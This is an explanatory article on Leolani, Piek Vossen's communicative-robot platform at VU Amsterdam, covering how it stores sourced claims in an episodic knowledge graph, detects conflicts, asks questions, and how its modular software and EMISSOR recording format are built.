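# Leolani, Piek Vossen's platform for communicative robots

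## What is Leolani, and what was it built to do?

Leolani is a conversational robot and the open-source software behind it, developed by the linguist Piek Vossen's research group at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. It talks with people to collect facts about them and its surroundings, and it records who supplied each fact. *Leolani* (Vossen, Baez and colleagues, 2018), the first paper on the system, includes a short sample conversation titled "Meeting a new person".

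In one conversation, the robot's camera picks up the face of a woman the software cannot match to anyone in its memory. Leolani greets her, says it would like to know her, gives its name and asks for hers. She answers that her name is Selene. The software stores her as a new friend (the team's label for a person the robot has met), and because speech recognition often garbles names, the robot repeats the name and waits for her to confirm it. The software then searches its memory and finds no place of origin for Selene, so the robot asks where she is from. She says Mexico. The software stores that too, looks up every friend from Mexico and finds only Selene, and the robot says, "Now I know 1 person from Mexico."

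The remark sounds stiff because a set of rules turns stored facts into English sentences. But the robot gets the number by searching those facts, so it would have said two if there had been a second Mexican visitor.

### Triples, graphs, queries and other minds

A triple is a fact written as subject, predicate and object, such as "Selene, is from, Mexico". This rigid format lets triples link up. If a store holds "Karla, lives in, Paris" and "Tom, lives in, Paris", both triples contain the same Paris, so a program can get from Karla to Tom through it. A store of triples linked this way is a knowledge graph. Vossen's group called the robot's knowledge graph its "brain" in the early papers and the episodic knowledge graph from 2021 on.

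A program retrieves facts from the store by sending it a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for triples. A simple query is a triple with a blank in it. To find the friends from Mexico, the software searches for every X that fits "X, is from, Mexico", and the store returns the matches. When a person asks Leolani a question, the software translates it into such a query. It also sends queries without being asked a question, for example when the camera recognises a face.

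In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute to others beliefs and perceptions that may differ from one's own or from the facts. Suppose a child watches someone move a toy from a box to a drawer while a friend is out of the room. A child with a theory of mind expects the friend to come back and look for it in the box.

Vossen illustrates what the idea means for a robot with an example in which two people each say that the same bag is theirs. Leolani stores each statement as a claim, a triple that a source has put forward and that the software does not assume is true. It links the claim to its source through a data model named GRaSP. The memory can then hold both statements, and the software can detect that they conflict. Storing both as facts would create a contradiction, and keeping only the latest would lose what the first person said.

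### The people, the robot and the money

Vossen, Selene Báez Santamaría, Lenka Bajčetić and Bram Kraaijeveld wrote the 2018 paper. The visitors in its sample dialogues are called Selene, Lenka and Bram, evidently after Vossen's three co-authors. Suzana Bašić joined them for the 2019 papers. Vossen's lab, the Computational Lexicology and Terminology Lab (CLTL, now the Computational Linguistics and Text Mining Lab), lists these papers in *Make Robots Talk (2017 - 2019)*. Its next list, *Make Robots Talk (2020 - 2024)*, adds Thomas Baier, Taewoon Kim, Lea Krause and Jaap Kruijt.

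In 2018, Vossen told Computable, a Dutch magazine for IT professionals, that the lab had worked on language for ten years and had owned a robot for one, which fits the starting date. That robot was a Pepper, a humanoid model from SoftBank. Coloured lights in its eyes show whether it is listening, looking or processing. Vossen observed that people who learn to read the lights know when to stay quiet, and start to treat the robot more as an instrument than as a person. The team chose the name Leolani, which they translate from Hawaiian as "voice of an angel", and gave the robot a female gender to make conversations feel more natural, so their papers refer to it as "she".

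Most of the early money came from the Spinoza Prize, a large personal research grant that the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO) awarded to Vossen in 2013, and the university also paid part. Masaryk University's *Pepper-related Research Projects*, a list of work with the same type of robot, dates Vossen's Spinoza project, "Understanding of language by machines", to 2014–2019. That project funded a follow-up, "Make Robots Talk and Think", in which, in March 2020, Báez Santamaría began a doctorate on trust as a relationship between social agents.

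### Why a robot should expect to be wrong

The 2018 paper begins, "People make mistakes; but machines err as well," and most of Leolani's design follows from that premise. The team argued that research on dialogue systems generally assumed that a system had processed its input correctly and could trust it. A robot that shares a room with people can't safely assume either, because it may misidentify an object on camera or mishear a name, and the person it is talking to may be mistaken or lying. Vossen and colleagues give the example of a child who gets hurt. The robot has to decide whether to rely on the child's account of the injury or on its own perception, and how differently to talk if it is speaking with a doctor instead.

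Vossen thinks better components would not solve the problem. He told Computable that speech technology will never be perfect, and that people fail to understand one another too. In his view, a robot needs to be able to talk about errors after they happen. He gave the example of a free-roaming robot that gets stuck. A bystander who knows nothing about its software can help only if the two can discuss what went wrong.

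The first goal is to handle uncertain and conflicting information, which the robot is supposed to do by asking questions. The team describes a "hunger" for social knowledge and a need to fill gaps and resolve conflicts. In the software, these are standing aims, called drives, that determine which question the robot asks next.

The second goal is to learn from open conversation, with no fixed topic or task. Vossen compared this to raising a child, in that people tell the robot in words what is wrong and what it ought to know, whereas other machines learn by trial and error. He split the process into correcting, learning and functioning. In correcting, people give the robot feedback on right and wrong answers. In learning, someone explains why things are as they are, and the robot stores the explanation. In functioning, human and robot negotiate a shared goal, agree on how to reach it and settle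 disputes by consensus. The first papers cover parts of correcting and learning but not negotiation over shared goals, and the 2018 paper leaves task-based dialogue to future work.

Leolani has to deal with three linguistic problems, which Vossen calls identity, reference and perspective. For example, object recognition might label somebody's mug a mobile phone, and the owner then has to correct the label and tell the robot whose mug it is (identity). When they next meet, the robot should be able to connect the words "my mug" to that object and that person (reference). Perspective covers the speaker's position and attitude, such as whether they are standing behind or in front of an object and whether they find it pleasant or threatening.

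The third goal is social. In *A communicative robot to learn about us and the world*, Vossen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues (2019) wrote that humans and robots need to communicate to build relationships, create common ground from shared experiences and build trust. The 2019 software scored how far the robot should trust each person it had talked to, but the team had yet to measure whether people trusted the robot or felt they had any relationship with it. They also said they did not intend to model human dialogue in full, since in their design "dialogues serve to satisfy the robot's drives".

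Later descriptions emphasize the agent's knowledge over the robot's body. In *Knowledge-centered conversational agents with a drive to learn*, Báez Santamaría (2024) described the aim as an agent that assesses the quality of its own knowledge and turns to people as diverse sources to improve it. Social conversation is the testing ground because it gives the agent access to personal and subjective information.

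### What came from Scassellati

The idea of giving a humanoid robot a theory of mind already existed in 2018. The team credits Brian Scassellati, who proposed it in his 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT and an article the next year. Scassellati followed the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen in breaking the skill down into simple detectors. One picks out static objects, which may be inanimate, another moving things, which may be alive, and a third things with eyes, which may have a mind and may or may not be looking back. A shared-attention mechanism builds on these detectors to establish that the robot and the person are looking at the same object. Scassellati then concentrated on the visual and motor skills a robot needs to find objects and eyes and work out where someone is looking.

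Vossen and colleagues adopted Scassellati's premise and used ready-made components for most of the sensing. By their account, he had not dealt with human communication or with storing its results, so they added both. Leolani processes language and stores what it has heard and seen in a lasting memory that allows for conflicts, errors, gaps and beliefs. To their knowledge, nobody had extended his work in this way before.

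Leolani's theory of mind differs somewhat from the one Scassellati started on. His detectors concern what another agent can see and is attending to before anyone has spoken, while Leolani's memory concerns what people have told it. The 2018 design provides for recording an emotion that software detects in a face or voice, but it has no step for inferring beliefs that people haven't stated. If Lenka never mentions where Bram is from, the graph contains nothing about Lenka's view. A robot that Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton presented in 2011 came closer to that kind of inference, since it ran simulations to estimate why a human teammate was behaving unexpectedly. The Leolani team objected that this robot did not represent and preserve the conflicting states.

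### The case against the chatbots of 2019

Vossen and colleagues meant Leolani to be more flexible than scripted dialogue systems and to have more purpose than neural chatbots, the two established kinds of dialogue software by 2019. Developers of a scripted system write the conversation in advance. This gives them control, but they must enter all the knowledge by hand, and the team argued that the result is narrow, breaks easily and is rarely fluent. The neural chatbots of the day were mostly sequence-to-sequence models, networks that learn to produce replies from large collections of existing dialogue, such as Ubuntu support chats, Twitter messages or film scripts. They were fluent and had a response to anything, but nobody could control them or explain their answers. The team's main objection was that a conversation with one left no explicit knowledge behind. Leolani was also meant to take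 the initiative in conversation, while many existing systems waited for the human to speak first.

Vossen raised another objection to statistical methods with Computable in 2018. If someone talks about a friend named Ronaldo, a system trained on frequencies will interpret the name as the footballer's, because the footballer dominates the data. To determine when to ignore the most frequent reading, a personal assistant needs a store of facts about its user.

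These arguments date from before large language models replaced sequence-to-sequence chatbots. The newer models can pick up from the conversation that Ronaldo is a friend, or write out its contents as triples when asked. The lab has worked with them too, and the CLTL list for 2022 includes a paper, co-written by Báez Santamaría, on using language models to construct knowledge bases. The concern about control has held up better. When Kruijt studied how people and robots adapt to each other's wording, he chose custom-built methods over models like ChatGPT because the custom methods made the robot's choices easier to control and explain, as VU Amsterdam's *Robots and Humans Communicate Better by Learning from Each Other’s Language Use* (2025) reports.

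### Care robots, proposed and tried

The practical uses Vossen has proposed are mostly in care. In a separate interview with Computable, he listed four roles for a communicative robot: monitor, companion, trainer and social activator. As a monitor, it could check that someone actually swallows their pills and sleeps, eats and drinks enough. It could also notice trembling, hesitation or unfinished sentences and compare them with the person's past behaviour. As a trainer, it might suggest a walk. It could offer puzzles, ask an old person when they last heard from a grandchild, or ask them at length about the past, which Vossen said people often lack the patience to do. In his 2018 interview, he also mentioned helping children with autism or dyslexia and people with dementia, guiding blind people, and working in jobs such as receptionist or shop assistant.

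All of these were proposals. In the care interview, Vossen said the robot was in a "pre-test" phase, was below the level of a five-year-old, and could not yet solve any problem in care. His group had never run a care project. He was looking for partners with access to patients or elderly people, and thought building such a network could take years.

He also saw that the robot's curiosity would cause trouble in a care home. A robot that tries to find out everything about everyone, and repeats what it hears along with the speaker's name, is what he calls a "gossip robot". It could leak private data or hurt someone's feelings. His remedy was to build in a rule that the robot passes on information only with the permission of the person who gave it. He insisted, too, that patients know from the start that they are dealing with a robot. A more immediate concern for the researchers was the law,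 which sets strict conditions for keeping face scans and personal profiles.

A project named "Alice meets Leolani", or Alani for short, took the work from proposal to trial. Alice is a care robot by the communication scientists Elly Konijn and Johan Hoorn, intended to ease loneliness among the elderly and help them live more independently, but it could not hold a real conversation outside a script. According to VU Amsterdam's record of the project, *Communicating with and Relating to Social Robots*, the premise was that bonding improves communication and better communication strengthens the bond. The plan was to combine a theory of affective bonding from the social sciences with Vossen's work on identity, reference and perspective, and to merge the two robots' software. Various scenarios would then be tested with different groups of users, in the lab and in the field, over short and long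 periods. NWO funded the project through its 2019 competition for digitalisation in the social sciences and humanities. It ran from January 2020 through December 2024, and the university lists it as finished.

The merger and some of the testing in that plan went ahead. VU Amsterdam's *A good conversation with Alice the robot* describes an Alice 2.0 that combines its own software with Leolani's and was being tested at the university's MediaLab and in several care centres. It gives no results and describes the improvement in Alice's conversations as a hope.

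In *A Conversational Agent for Structured Diary Construction*, Vossen, Báez Santamaría and Baier describe a more modest use in health care, in which the agent doesn't act as a companion. It asks people about their lives and arranges the answers in a knowledge graph as a timeline of events. They argue that such a diary would give medical researchers the context they need to interpret how a person is functioning physically, socially and mentally.

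In Kruijt's experiments, a person and a robot played a game resembling "Guess Who?" in which they repeatedly described the people in their pictures to each other. Human pairs soon settle on nicknames and other short references, but people playing with the robot kept giving fairly detailed descriptions. The person and the robot did come to understand each other better over time. Kruijt named social robots in care homes as an application, but said in an account VU Amsterdam published in August 2025 that much work remains before such robots can be good companions.

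## How does Leolani remember who said what, and decide what to say?

GRaSP, short for Grounded Representation and Source Perspective, stores a claim separately from each occasion when someone makes it. In 2018, Vossen and colleagues illustrated this with a disagreement. Lenka tells the robot that Bram is laughing, but she is unsure and surprised. Selene, who is also there, says Bram isn't laughing. Lenka then agrees with Selene.

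### One claim, three mentions

From Lenka's first sentence, the software creates an event (a laugh) and the claim that Bram is the person laughing, written as the triple "laugh, has actor, Bram". It also creates a mention, a record that points to the exact stretch of speech containing the claim. The mention lists Lenka as the source, and the turn it comes from is dated 12 May 2018. The software attaches her perspective, meaning her attitude to the claim, to the mention.

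Selene's sentence, "No, Bram is not laughing", yields the same claim because the software extracts negation separately from the triple. Her sentence therefore adds only a new mention and her perspective. Lenka's reply to her, "Yes, you are right", doesn't name Bram or laughing, but in the team's model it is a third mention of the same claim.

| Utterance | Source | Perspective on the claim that Bram is laughing |
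|---|---|---|
| Bram is laughing | Lenka | Confirms it, uncertain, surprised |
| No, Bram is not laughing | Selene | Denies it, certain |
| Yes, you are right | Lenka | Denies it, certain |

The software overwrites nothing, so Lenka's first view stays in memory next to her second. A query for everyone who has denied the claim would return both women, and another query could find people who changed their minds. In a footnote to *A modular architecture for creating multimodal agents*, Baier, Baez Santamaria and Vossen (2022) say that the agent's memory keeps everything and has no limit.

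In the 2018 example, however, all three turns have the same date and no clock time. The turn numbers show which of Lenka's statements came first, but Selene's is from a separate chat, so the triples don't establish whether she spoke before or after Lenka changed her mind. A robot would need finer timestamps to explain why Lenka did so.

The robot's perceptions go into the same store. If the software recognises Bram on camera, it can link him to the Bram the women are talking about, and a facial-expression detector could add that he looks sad. In the 2022 design, Baier and colleagues attribute claims to the speaker and perceptions to a sensor. A speaker's perspective can include confirmation or denial, certainty, sentiment and emotion, while a sensor's consists only of a certainty value.

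The software infers a speaker's perspective from fairly simple clues. In 2019, it used a short list of verbs such as "like" and "think", along with modal verbs and words such as "never". Vossen and colleagues called the result a rough estimate. The software would presumably store a sarcastic "Bram is laughing" as sincere.

### Turning a new fact into a thought

The 2019 version added thoughts, which are patterns the software finds in the knowledge graph. Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier (2022) explain in *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs* that after each change to the graph, the software runs a series of handwritten SPARQL queries, each of which looks for one kind of pattern. Each kind of thought belongs to a drive, such as making the robot's knowledge more complete or improving its connection with the person it is talking to.

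In one example, a person tells the robot they like reading. The software has no entry for reading, so the robot asks whether it is something people do. The person replies that people read books, and the robot asks what else they read.

The team defined eight types of thought in 2019. One of them, trust, is a score, and the other seven are patterns of triples. The table below gives an example of each pattern. Three of the utterances come from *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations* (Baez Santamaria, Wang and Vossen, 2024), which turned the patterns into a formal list. The other examples follow the 2019 paper.

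| Thought | What is in the graph | What the robot can say |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality conflict | "Karla, lives in, Paris" and "Karla, lives in, Amsterdam" | "I heard Karla lives in Amsterdam, not in Paris" |
| Negation conflict | One source confirms "Karla, lives in, Paris" and another denies it | "You say that Karla lives in Paris, but I have heard she does not" |
| Statement novelty | Gabriela and the current speaker both made the same claim | "Gabriela also mentioned that Karla lives in Paris" |
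| Entity novelty | "Karla, visited, Morocco", with no earlier mention of Morocco | A remark that it has never heard of Morocco |
| Subject gap | Karla is a person and people live in cities, but she has no city | A question about where she lives |
| Object gap | "Karla, likes, Scrappy-Doo", with nothing on what Scrappy-Doo is | "What is Scrappy_Doo?" |
| Overlap | "Karla, lives in, Paris" and "Tom, lives in, Paris" | "Do you know my friend Tom who also lives in Paris?" |

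Statement novelty covers both new claims and claims the robot has heard before. The software checks whether the robot has heard a claim before and, if so, retrieves the earlier source.

Subject gaps depend on an ontology, a file in which the developers define kinds of things and the properties they can have. The team wrote one called "Nice to Meet You", and the robot's questions about a new acquaintance come from its list of properties, such as where a person is from, what they like and whom they know. The developers did not limit the things people can mention. If Karla says she likes Scrappy-Doo, the software stores the name as the speech recogniser delivers it, and the object gap prompts the robot to ask a person about it or look it up in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

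The answers can lead to further thoughts. Once the software has learned that Scrappy-Doo is a dog and that dogs are mammals, it can connect him to Felix, a cat Tom likes, because cats are mammals too. The robot might then ask Karla, "Do you like Felix too?" Liking a cartoon dog is weak evidence for liking a cat, but the robot is asking a question, so Karla can say no.

With this many patterns, one remark can produce a long list of candidate responses. Vossen and colleagues saw the risk that the robot would keep asking questions forever. They noted that it lacked two of the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, which are to be relevant and to say only as much as the situation requires. As a stopgap, the 2019 software chose at random when it had too many responses, and treated information as more relevant if it was recent or connected to the speaker. If Karla is standing in front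 of the robot, new information about her counts as highly relevant, as does anything that links to an earlier conversation with her. The 2024 paper replaces this method with a learned choice.

### When two answers are one too many

Whether two triples conflict depends on how many values a predicate can have. In a sample dialogue from 2018, Lenka tells the robot that Bram likes romantic movies, then leaves. Bram comes in and says he likes science fiction movies. The software looks up what Bram likes and finds two answers instead of the expected one. The robot says it is surprised and repeats both claims, attributing the first to Lenka and the second to Bram.

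But plenty of people like both. The software treated "likes" like "was born in", where a second country would rule out the first. Vossen and colleagues knew the difference, and wrote in the same paper that the values in a list of answers may either exclude one another or all be true, and that each case calls for a different response. In 2019, they limited cardinality conflicts to predicates that allow only one object, using a birth in France and a birth in Japan as the example. The 2024 pattern applies only to predicates that the ontology limits to one value. If "likes" has no such limit, Bram's two genres are only an overlap, which might lead to a remark like the paper's "You ate french food and now moroccan food."

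A limit of one value can still produce false conflicts when facts change. If one speaker says Karla lives in Paris and another says a year later that she lives in Amsterdam, they may both have been right when they spoke. The date on a mention shows when somebody made a claim, not necessarily the period it covers. In 2019, the team planned to record whether a statement concerned the past, present or future. The 2024 format can attach a duration to a claim, such as that Diana has lived in Paris for five years, but the pattern for cardinality conflicts does not compare periods.

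When the 2019 software found a conflict, the robot raised it with the person speaking and also confronted the source of the earlier claim. It could ask for clarification, but the software had no procedure for deciding who was right. Vossen and colleagues wrote that it "only reports uncertainties and conflicts". They did not regard unresolved conflicts as a problem in themselves, because the robot could store and discuss them. For a later version they planned to check claims against other sources, such as DBpedia, which could help with public facts like where Paris is but probably not with personal ones like Bram's taste in films. They also planned for the robot to eventually form its own judgment from the evidence.

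### Do you believe Lenka?

In another 2018 dialogue, Bram asks the robot where Lenka is from. The robot answers that she is from Serbia and that Lenka said so. When Bram asks, "Do you believe Lenka?", the software looks up the perspectives stored with her statement and finds no uncertainty or denial, and the robot says, "I believe her."

Belief here means only that the memory contains no sign of doubt, so a lie told confidently would count as believed if nobody had contradicted it. Vossen told Computable that the robot's decisions should also take trust into account.

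The 2019 trust score is based on a person's whole record with the robot: how much they have talked, how much the robot has learned from them and how many conflicts they have generated. *The Leolani Brain module for knowledge representation*, the description of the team's memory software on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists essentially the same three factors. Neither it nor the 2019 paper gives a formula or weights for the factors.

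Counting conflicts is a crude way to measure reliability, because a person who corrects a false claim also creates a conflict. When Selene denied that Bram was laughing, Lenka accepted the correction, but counting conflicts could still lower Selene's score. The graph contains better evidence. According to the 2019 paper, it can show how often each person changes their opinion, and who says things about others that those others deny. The team left it to a future version to handle conflicts differently based on trust.

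### Telling one chair from another

The robot can recognize individual people by their faces, but it can only recognize what type of object something is, such as a chair. The first version therefore stored a single chair and linked everything anyone said about any chair to it. If Tom and Karla each said they owned a chair in different rooms, the robot would record two owners for the same chair. Creating a new entry at every sighting would be no better, since it would scatter information about one chair across dozens of entries.

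The 2019 solution uses contexts, each of which records one situation at a particular time and place and links to the people, objects and conversations the robot encountered there. The software starts a new context when somebody switches the robot on. The robot scans its surroundings for people and objects, and the software gathers basic location data, such as the IP address. The software then compares this information with every earlier context. The comparison is meant to use only things that persist, such as furniture and room dimensions, and not temporary things such as conversations.

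If the overlap is large enough, the software infers the robot is back in a known place, and the robot can ask for confirmation when the match is uncertain. If nothing matches, the robot asks what the new place is called. The software decides which chair is which only after identifying the place. In a new place, it treats every object as new. In a known place, it pairs the objects in view with those from the most recent context there. If there are fewer chairs than before, it assumes the missing ones still exist somewhere, and if there are more, it adds entries for the extras.

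Vossen and colleagues describe three contexts. The first is Armando's office, with Tom, Gabriela, two chairs and two laptops. In the second, the robot sees Tom, two chairs and two laptops, but Karla instead of Gabriela. The software infers that this is the same office with the same chairs and laptops. In the third, only Tom and one chair match, and there is a potted plant, so the robot has to ask for its own location.

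The method relies on the types and numbers of objects, so it makes mistakes easily. If someone replaced both office chairs overnight, the software would take the new ones for the old ones. If Tom wheeled his chair into another room, the software would record it as a new chair. Conversation can sometimes correct these errors. When the same person claims a similar chair in two places, the software registers a weak conflict, and the robot may ask whether it is the same chair. If different people claim the chairs, there is no conflict, because the graph already has two chairs. The team planned to add properties such as colour to help tell them apart. According to the CLTL list, the group published a separate paper on context awareness later in 2019.

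Sometimes the robot gets even the type of object wrong. In a 2018 dialogue, it tells Bram that it has just seen a cat, and he replies that the animal is a rabbit. The software relabels the image as a rabbit and stores it. If the robot sees the animal again, it calls it a rabbit even when the recogniser gives "cat" the higher score. When Selene later asks whether the robot has ever seen a cat, it says no.

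The correction makes sense if Bram is right, but the software accepts it on his word alone. It also handles this disagreement differently from the one about laughing. Vossen and colleagues note that the 2018 robot detected objects constantly but stored them only when people referred to them. In the dialogue, the robot stores the image with Bram's label, and its later answer doesn't mention the original classification from the camera. The 2022 format could keep both labels, since it stores perceptions as claims with a sensor as their source.

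### Does this amount to a theory of mind?

The team justifies the term "theory of mind" by pointing to Leolani's separation of claims from facts. This separation lets its memory represent false beliefs, which a memory that stores only facts cannot do. For example, it can record that Lenka and Selene disagreed about Bram without settling who was right. Vossen gave Computable much the same explanation, and said children develop a theory of mind from their second year. In 2022, Baier and colleagues wrote that the model can express that people "believe or deny" facts at particular moments, with some degree of certainty.

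The software records what people assert, though. They may believe something different, or have beliefs they never mention. Psychologists separate assertion from belief with false-belief tests, such as the one in which a toy is moved to a drawer. The 2018 and 2019 papers don't report such a test of Leolani, so the result has to be inferred from the design.

Suppose Selene leaves her mug on the desk in Armando's office. While she is away, Tom puts it in a drawer and tells the robot. Where does Selene think the mug is?

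If she never mentioned it, the software has no claim of hers to retrieve. The context may show that she and the mug were in the same room, but none of the documented thoughts turns that into a belief. The robot could report only Tom's claim that the mug is in the drawer.

If she told the robot before leaving that the mug was on the desk, the software could retrieve her statement and answer correctly. If she told it the same thing but then stayed and silently watched Tom put the mug away, her recorded claims would be the same, so the software would give the same answer, which would now be wrong. The design lets the robot remember what people tell it, which is a useful part of a theory of mind because people learn a great deal about one another's beliefs this way. But it can't replace working out what someone knows from what they have seen.

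The 2022 format may already contain some of the missing information. It stores detections of people and objects as events in time, so a developer could write a query to find who was present when the mug moved. The software would also need an estimate of what each person could see and a rule that only people who see a change update their beliefs. Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues (2017) had already described a home robot that combined dialogue with "perspective-aware monitoring" of its surroundings and of human activity, which is closer to the input this requires.

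Leolani falls further short of a stricter definition of theory of mind. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that a machine should predict what other agents will do, explain why, and continually update its models of them. It should also use its own way of thinking to simulate people about whom it has no evidence. Leolani's growing record of each person partly meets the requirement for continual updating, but the documented design has no step for simulating people or predicting their behaviour. The robot chooses its next action using its own beliefs, desires and intentions, a scheme taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The graph has no equivalent set for Lenka, so the software can look up that she changed her mind about Bram but can't work out what she is likely to do next.

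## How is the software built, and what can others reuse?

The first Leolani software ran on one robot, the Pepper, and Vossen and colleagues organised it in four layers. The signal processing layer handled sound and images, mostly with ready-made components: Google's speech recognition service, OpenFace for recognising faces and the Inception neural network for recognising objects. The natural language layer classified each transcribed sentence as a question or a statement, then used handwritten rules to find its subject, predicate and object. The knowledge representation layer stored the knowledge graph in GraphDB, a database for triples, and could also query the question-answering service Wolfram Alpha.

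The fourth layer, conversation flow, was the controller, and it applied the belief-desire-intention scheme. The robot's beliefs were whatever the other layers had sensed, parsed or retrieved, and its desires came from its "hunger" for social knowledge. The controller used these to select an intention from a library of plans, such as looking for someone to talk to, meeting a new person or greeting a known one. Within a conversation, it chose between asking a question, stating a fact, listening and replying.

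### Why the team rebuilt it

One reason was that the original code was written in Python 2, the version used with NAOqi, SoftBank's software for controlling the Pepper robot. CLTL stopped work on the code after Python's developers retired that version in 2020. Even before then, the object recognition software had to run as a separate program because it needed Python 3.6.

The other reason was research. Baier and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers who want to study conversations in real surroundings must be able to record them in full and swap parts of the system freely to see what difference each part makes. This is hard with a robot because sounds, images and facial expressions are noisy and do not line up in time, and how one is interpreted often depends on another.

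In *A modular architecture for creating multimodal embodied agents*, Baier, Báez Santamaría and Vossen (2025) present the rebuilt platform as an answer to the more general question of how to balance flexibility and control. They use "flexibility" to mean that an agent responds fluently in any context, and "control" to mean that its responses are transparent and faithful to explicitly defined goals and principles. The group had already raised this question in 2019, when it criticized scripted systems and neural chatbots.

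The December 2025 journal paper in *Dialogue & Discourse* relies on three parts of the platform. The event bus, a shared message channel, lets developers combine sensors and interpretation components as they like. Higher-level intents steer the sequence of events towards a goal. The episodic knowledge graph is a long-term memory that gives an agent coherence and continuity across interactions. The 2022 preprint already included all three, but its abstract is mainly about connecting components and recording what they do. The 2025 abstract gives control equal weight, and the paper's full title describes the memory as "explainable and controllable".

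The preprint stressed flexibility for developers, for whom an event bus makes it easy to assemble a different agent. Flexibility in conversation, meaning whether that agent responds fluently, depends on the component that generates its replies.

### One sentence on the event bus

Every message on the event bus has a topic, such as "audio-in" or "text-out". Each component subscribes to topics, processes the messages that arrive and posts its results under another topic. Components don't call each other directly, so a developer can replace one without changing the code of the others.

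Suppose Carl, whom the robot has met before, says, "I am from Amsterdam." The microphone posts an audio signal with a start and an end time. A voice activity detector marks the part that contains human speech, and a speech recogniser transcribes it and posts the text.

Other components then mark the expressions that refer to people and things, and link each one to an identifier in the knowledge graph. For this sentence, they need to link "I" to Carl and "Amsterdam" to the city. They can use names, context and earlier encounters. If an expression remains unclear, the robot can ask a question, such as the preprint's example, "Which waiter?"

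The software can now turn the sentence into the triple "Carl, is from, Amsterdam" and add it to the graph as a claim by Carl. This triggers the search for thoughts, and a response generator selects one result and puts it into English. A text-to-speech component then turns the reply into audio for the loudspeaker. An audio controller mutes the microphone while the robot talks, presumably so the software does not transcribe the robot's own voice.

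If the transcribed speech is a question, the software converts it into a SPARQL query, and another component phrases the answer, taking into account how certain the information is, who supplied it and when. For images, one component draws a box around each face and estimates the person's age and gender, a second compares the face with those of known people, and the software records the encounter in the graph.

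Such a long chain passes errors along. If the speech recogniser mistakenly outputs "Rotterdam", the later components will process the wrong city without any sign of an error, and the graph will contain a false claim attributed to Carl. As a partial remedy, developers can run several speech recognisers or triple extractors at once and combine their outputs by voting. In 2022 the platform offered three of each. Voting helps when the components make different mistakes, but probably much less when they all get an unusual name wrong.

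The bus also lets a developer run the components together in one Python program on a laptop, or as separate processes on many machines, without changing their code. Separate processes can use different versions of Python or different programming languages, which would have solved the group's earlier trouble with object recognition. In 2022 each of the team's own agents was a single Python program, but the platform's later documentation also describes running the components separately.

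To add outside software, developers convert its input and output to the platform's data format and connect it to the bus. Baier and colleagues say this usually requires no change to the software itself. Developers can add language models in the same way. The text components of 2022 already included some transformer models, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The team's diary agent for health care, which runs on the same platform, uses a fine-tuned language model to turn what patients say into triples, but its memory is still an explicit graph that people can inspect.

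### Switching components on and off

By default, components respond whenever a message with the right topic appears, so an agent with two chat components would answer every remark twice. To prevent this, developers can define what the preprint calls intentions and the 2025 paper calls intents. An intention represents a task or goal. It specifies which components are active while the agent pursues that goal and which intentions may follow once the agent reaches it. Intentions can have different priorities, and each stays active until the agent resolves it.

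Baier and colleagues had implemented eight intentions by 2022. The greeting intention starts when the camera picks up a new face, and the agent either greets the person by name or asks for their name. The goodbye intention ends the recording of the encounter when the face disappears or the person says something like "bye". Two others answer questions about the agent itself and about what it has recently seen, and one asks for consent. The remaining three hold conversations through either the knowledge graph, the scripted replies of the 1960s chatbot Eliza, or Blenderbot, a neural chatbot from 2020.

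A developer could chain these so that the agent greets Carl, asks for his consent, talks with him using the knowledge graph and says goodbye when he leaves. Replacing the graph with Eliza would produce a different agent with the same greeting, consent request and goodbye. The 2025 paper lists this as a main benefit of the platform, since researchers can define several agents and compare their behaviour without writing the complex software that handles the sensors.

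The control an intention provides depends on what it activates. A developer can trace a reply from the graph to a stored claim and the person who made that claim. When Blenderbot is active, the intention determines that Blenderbot answers, but not what it generates.

In the consent intention, the agent asks people for permission to keep their data and to share it for research. If they don't give permission, the agent removes the episodic data after the interaction, both the recording and what the conversation added to the knowledge graph. This is an exception to the rule that the memory never forgets anything. The software still records the conversation while it lasts, even if the person refuses. If the greeting comes first, the software also analyses the person's face before the agent asks.

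The preprint does not discuss people who are absent. If Karla consents and mentions that Tom lives in Paris, the graph keeps that claim even though nobody has asked Tom for his consent. Vossen also wanted a robot to have separate permission before it repeats what someone told it, but the robot does not ask for this permission in any of the eight intentions.

### What EMISSOR records

The knowledge graph contains what the software concluded from a conversation. To find out why a conclusion was wrong, researchers also need the sound and images it was based on. *EMISSOR* (Báez Santamaría, Baier et al., 2021) introduced a format and tools for storing the recordings and the conclusions and linking them. The name stands for "Episodic Memories and Interpretations with Situated Scenario-based Ontological References".

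EMISSOR stores each interaction as a scenario, a folder containing the original audio, images, video and text, the triples extracted from them, and a description of the time, place and participants. A separate file for each type of signal divides the material into segments, such as a few words of a transcript, a stretch of sound or a box around a face. Segments don't need to start or stop together, but they all have positions on a common timeline, the temporal ruler, so a researcher can see what was in view when somebody said a particular word.

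People and programs can attach annotations to any segment. Each annotation has a type, a value, a source and a time. The value can be a plain label such as "face" or the identifier of a particular person or object in the knowledge graph. If a box in an image and a word in a transcript are both annotated with Carl's identifier, the two are linked. The context of a conversation in the graph corresponds to the scenario in EMISSOR, and each claim in the graph corresponds to a signal in EMISSOR.

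One of the team's examples shows why this link is useful. A camera records an unknown face and, a moment later, the face of Carl. Carl then asks, "Do you know my daughter Carla?" From the sentence, the software gets a name and a family relationship that it couldn't get from the camera. By combining these with the images, it might infer that the first face was Carla's and add her identifier to the earlier segment. That would be a guess, since Carl could be standing next to a stranger, but the recording is still available to check it against.

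In a longer sample scenario, Carl tells Leolani that he can't find his pillbox, the robot sees it under the table and tells him, and Carl confirms that he has found it. The graph represents that Leolani knows where the box is while Carl still doesn't.

The 2021 version could place segments in time but not yet in space, and its interactions involved no movement or navigation. It would therefore have been poorly suited to a robot that drove around a room while people walked past.

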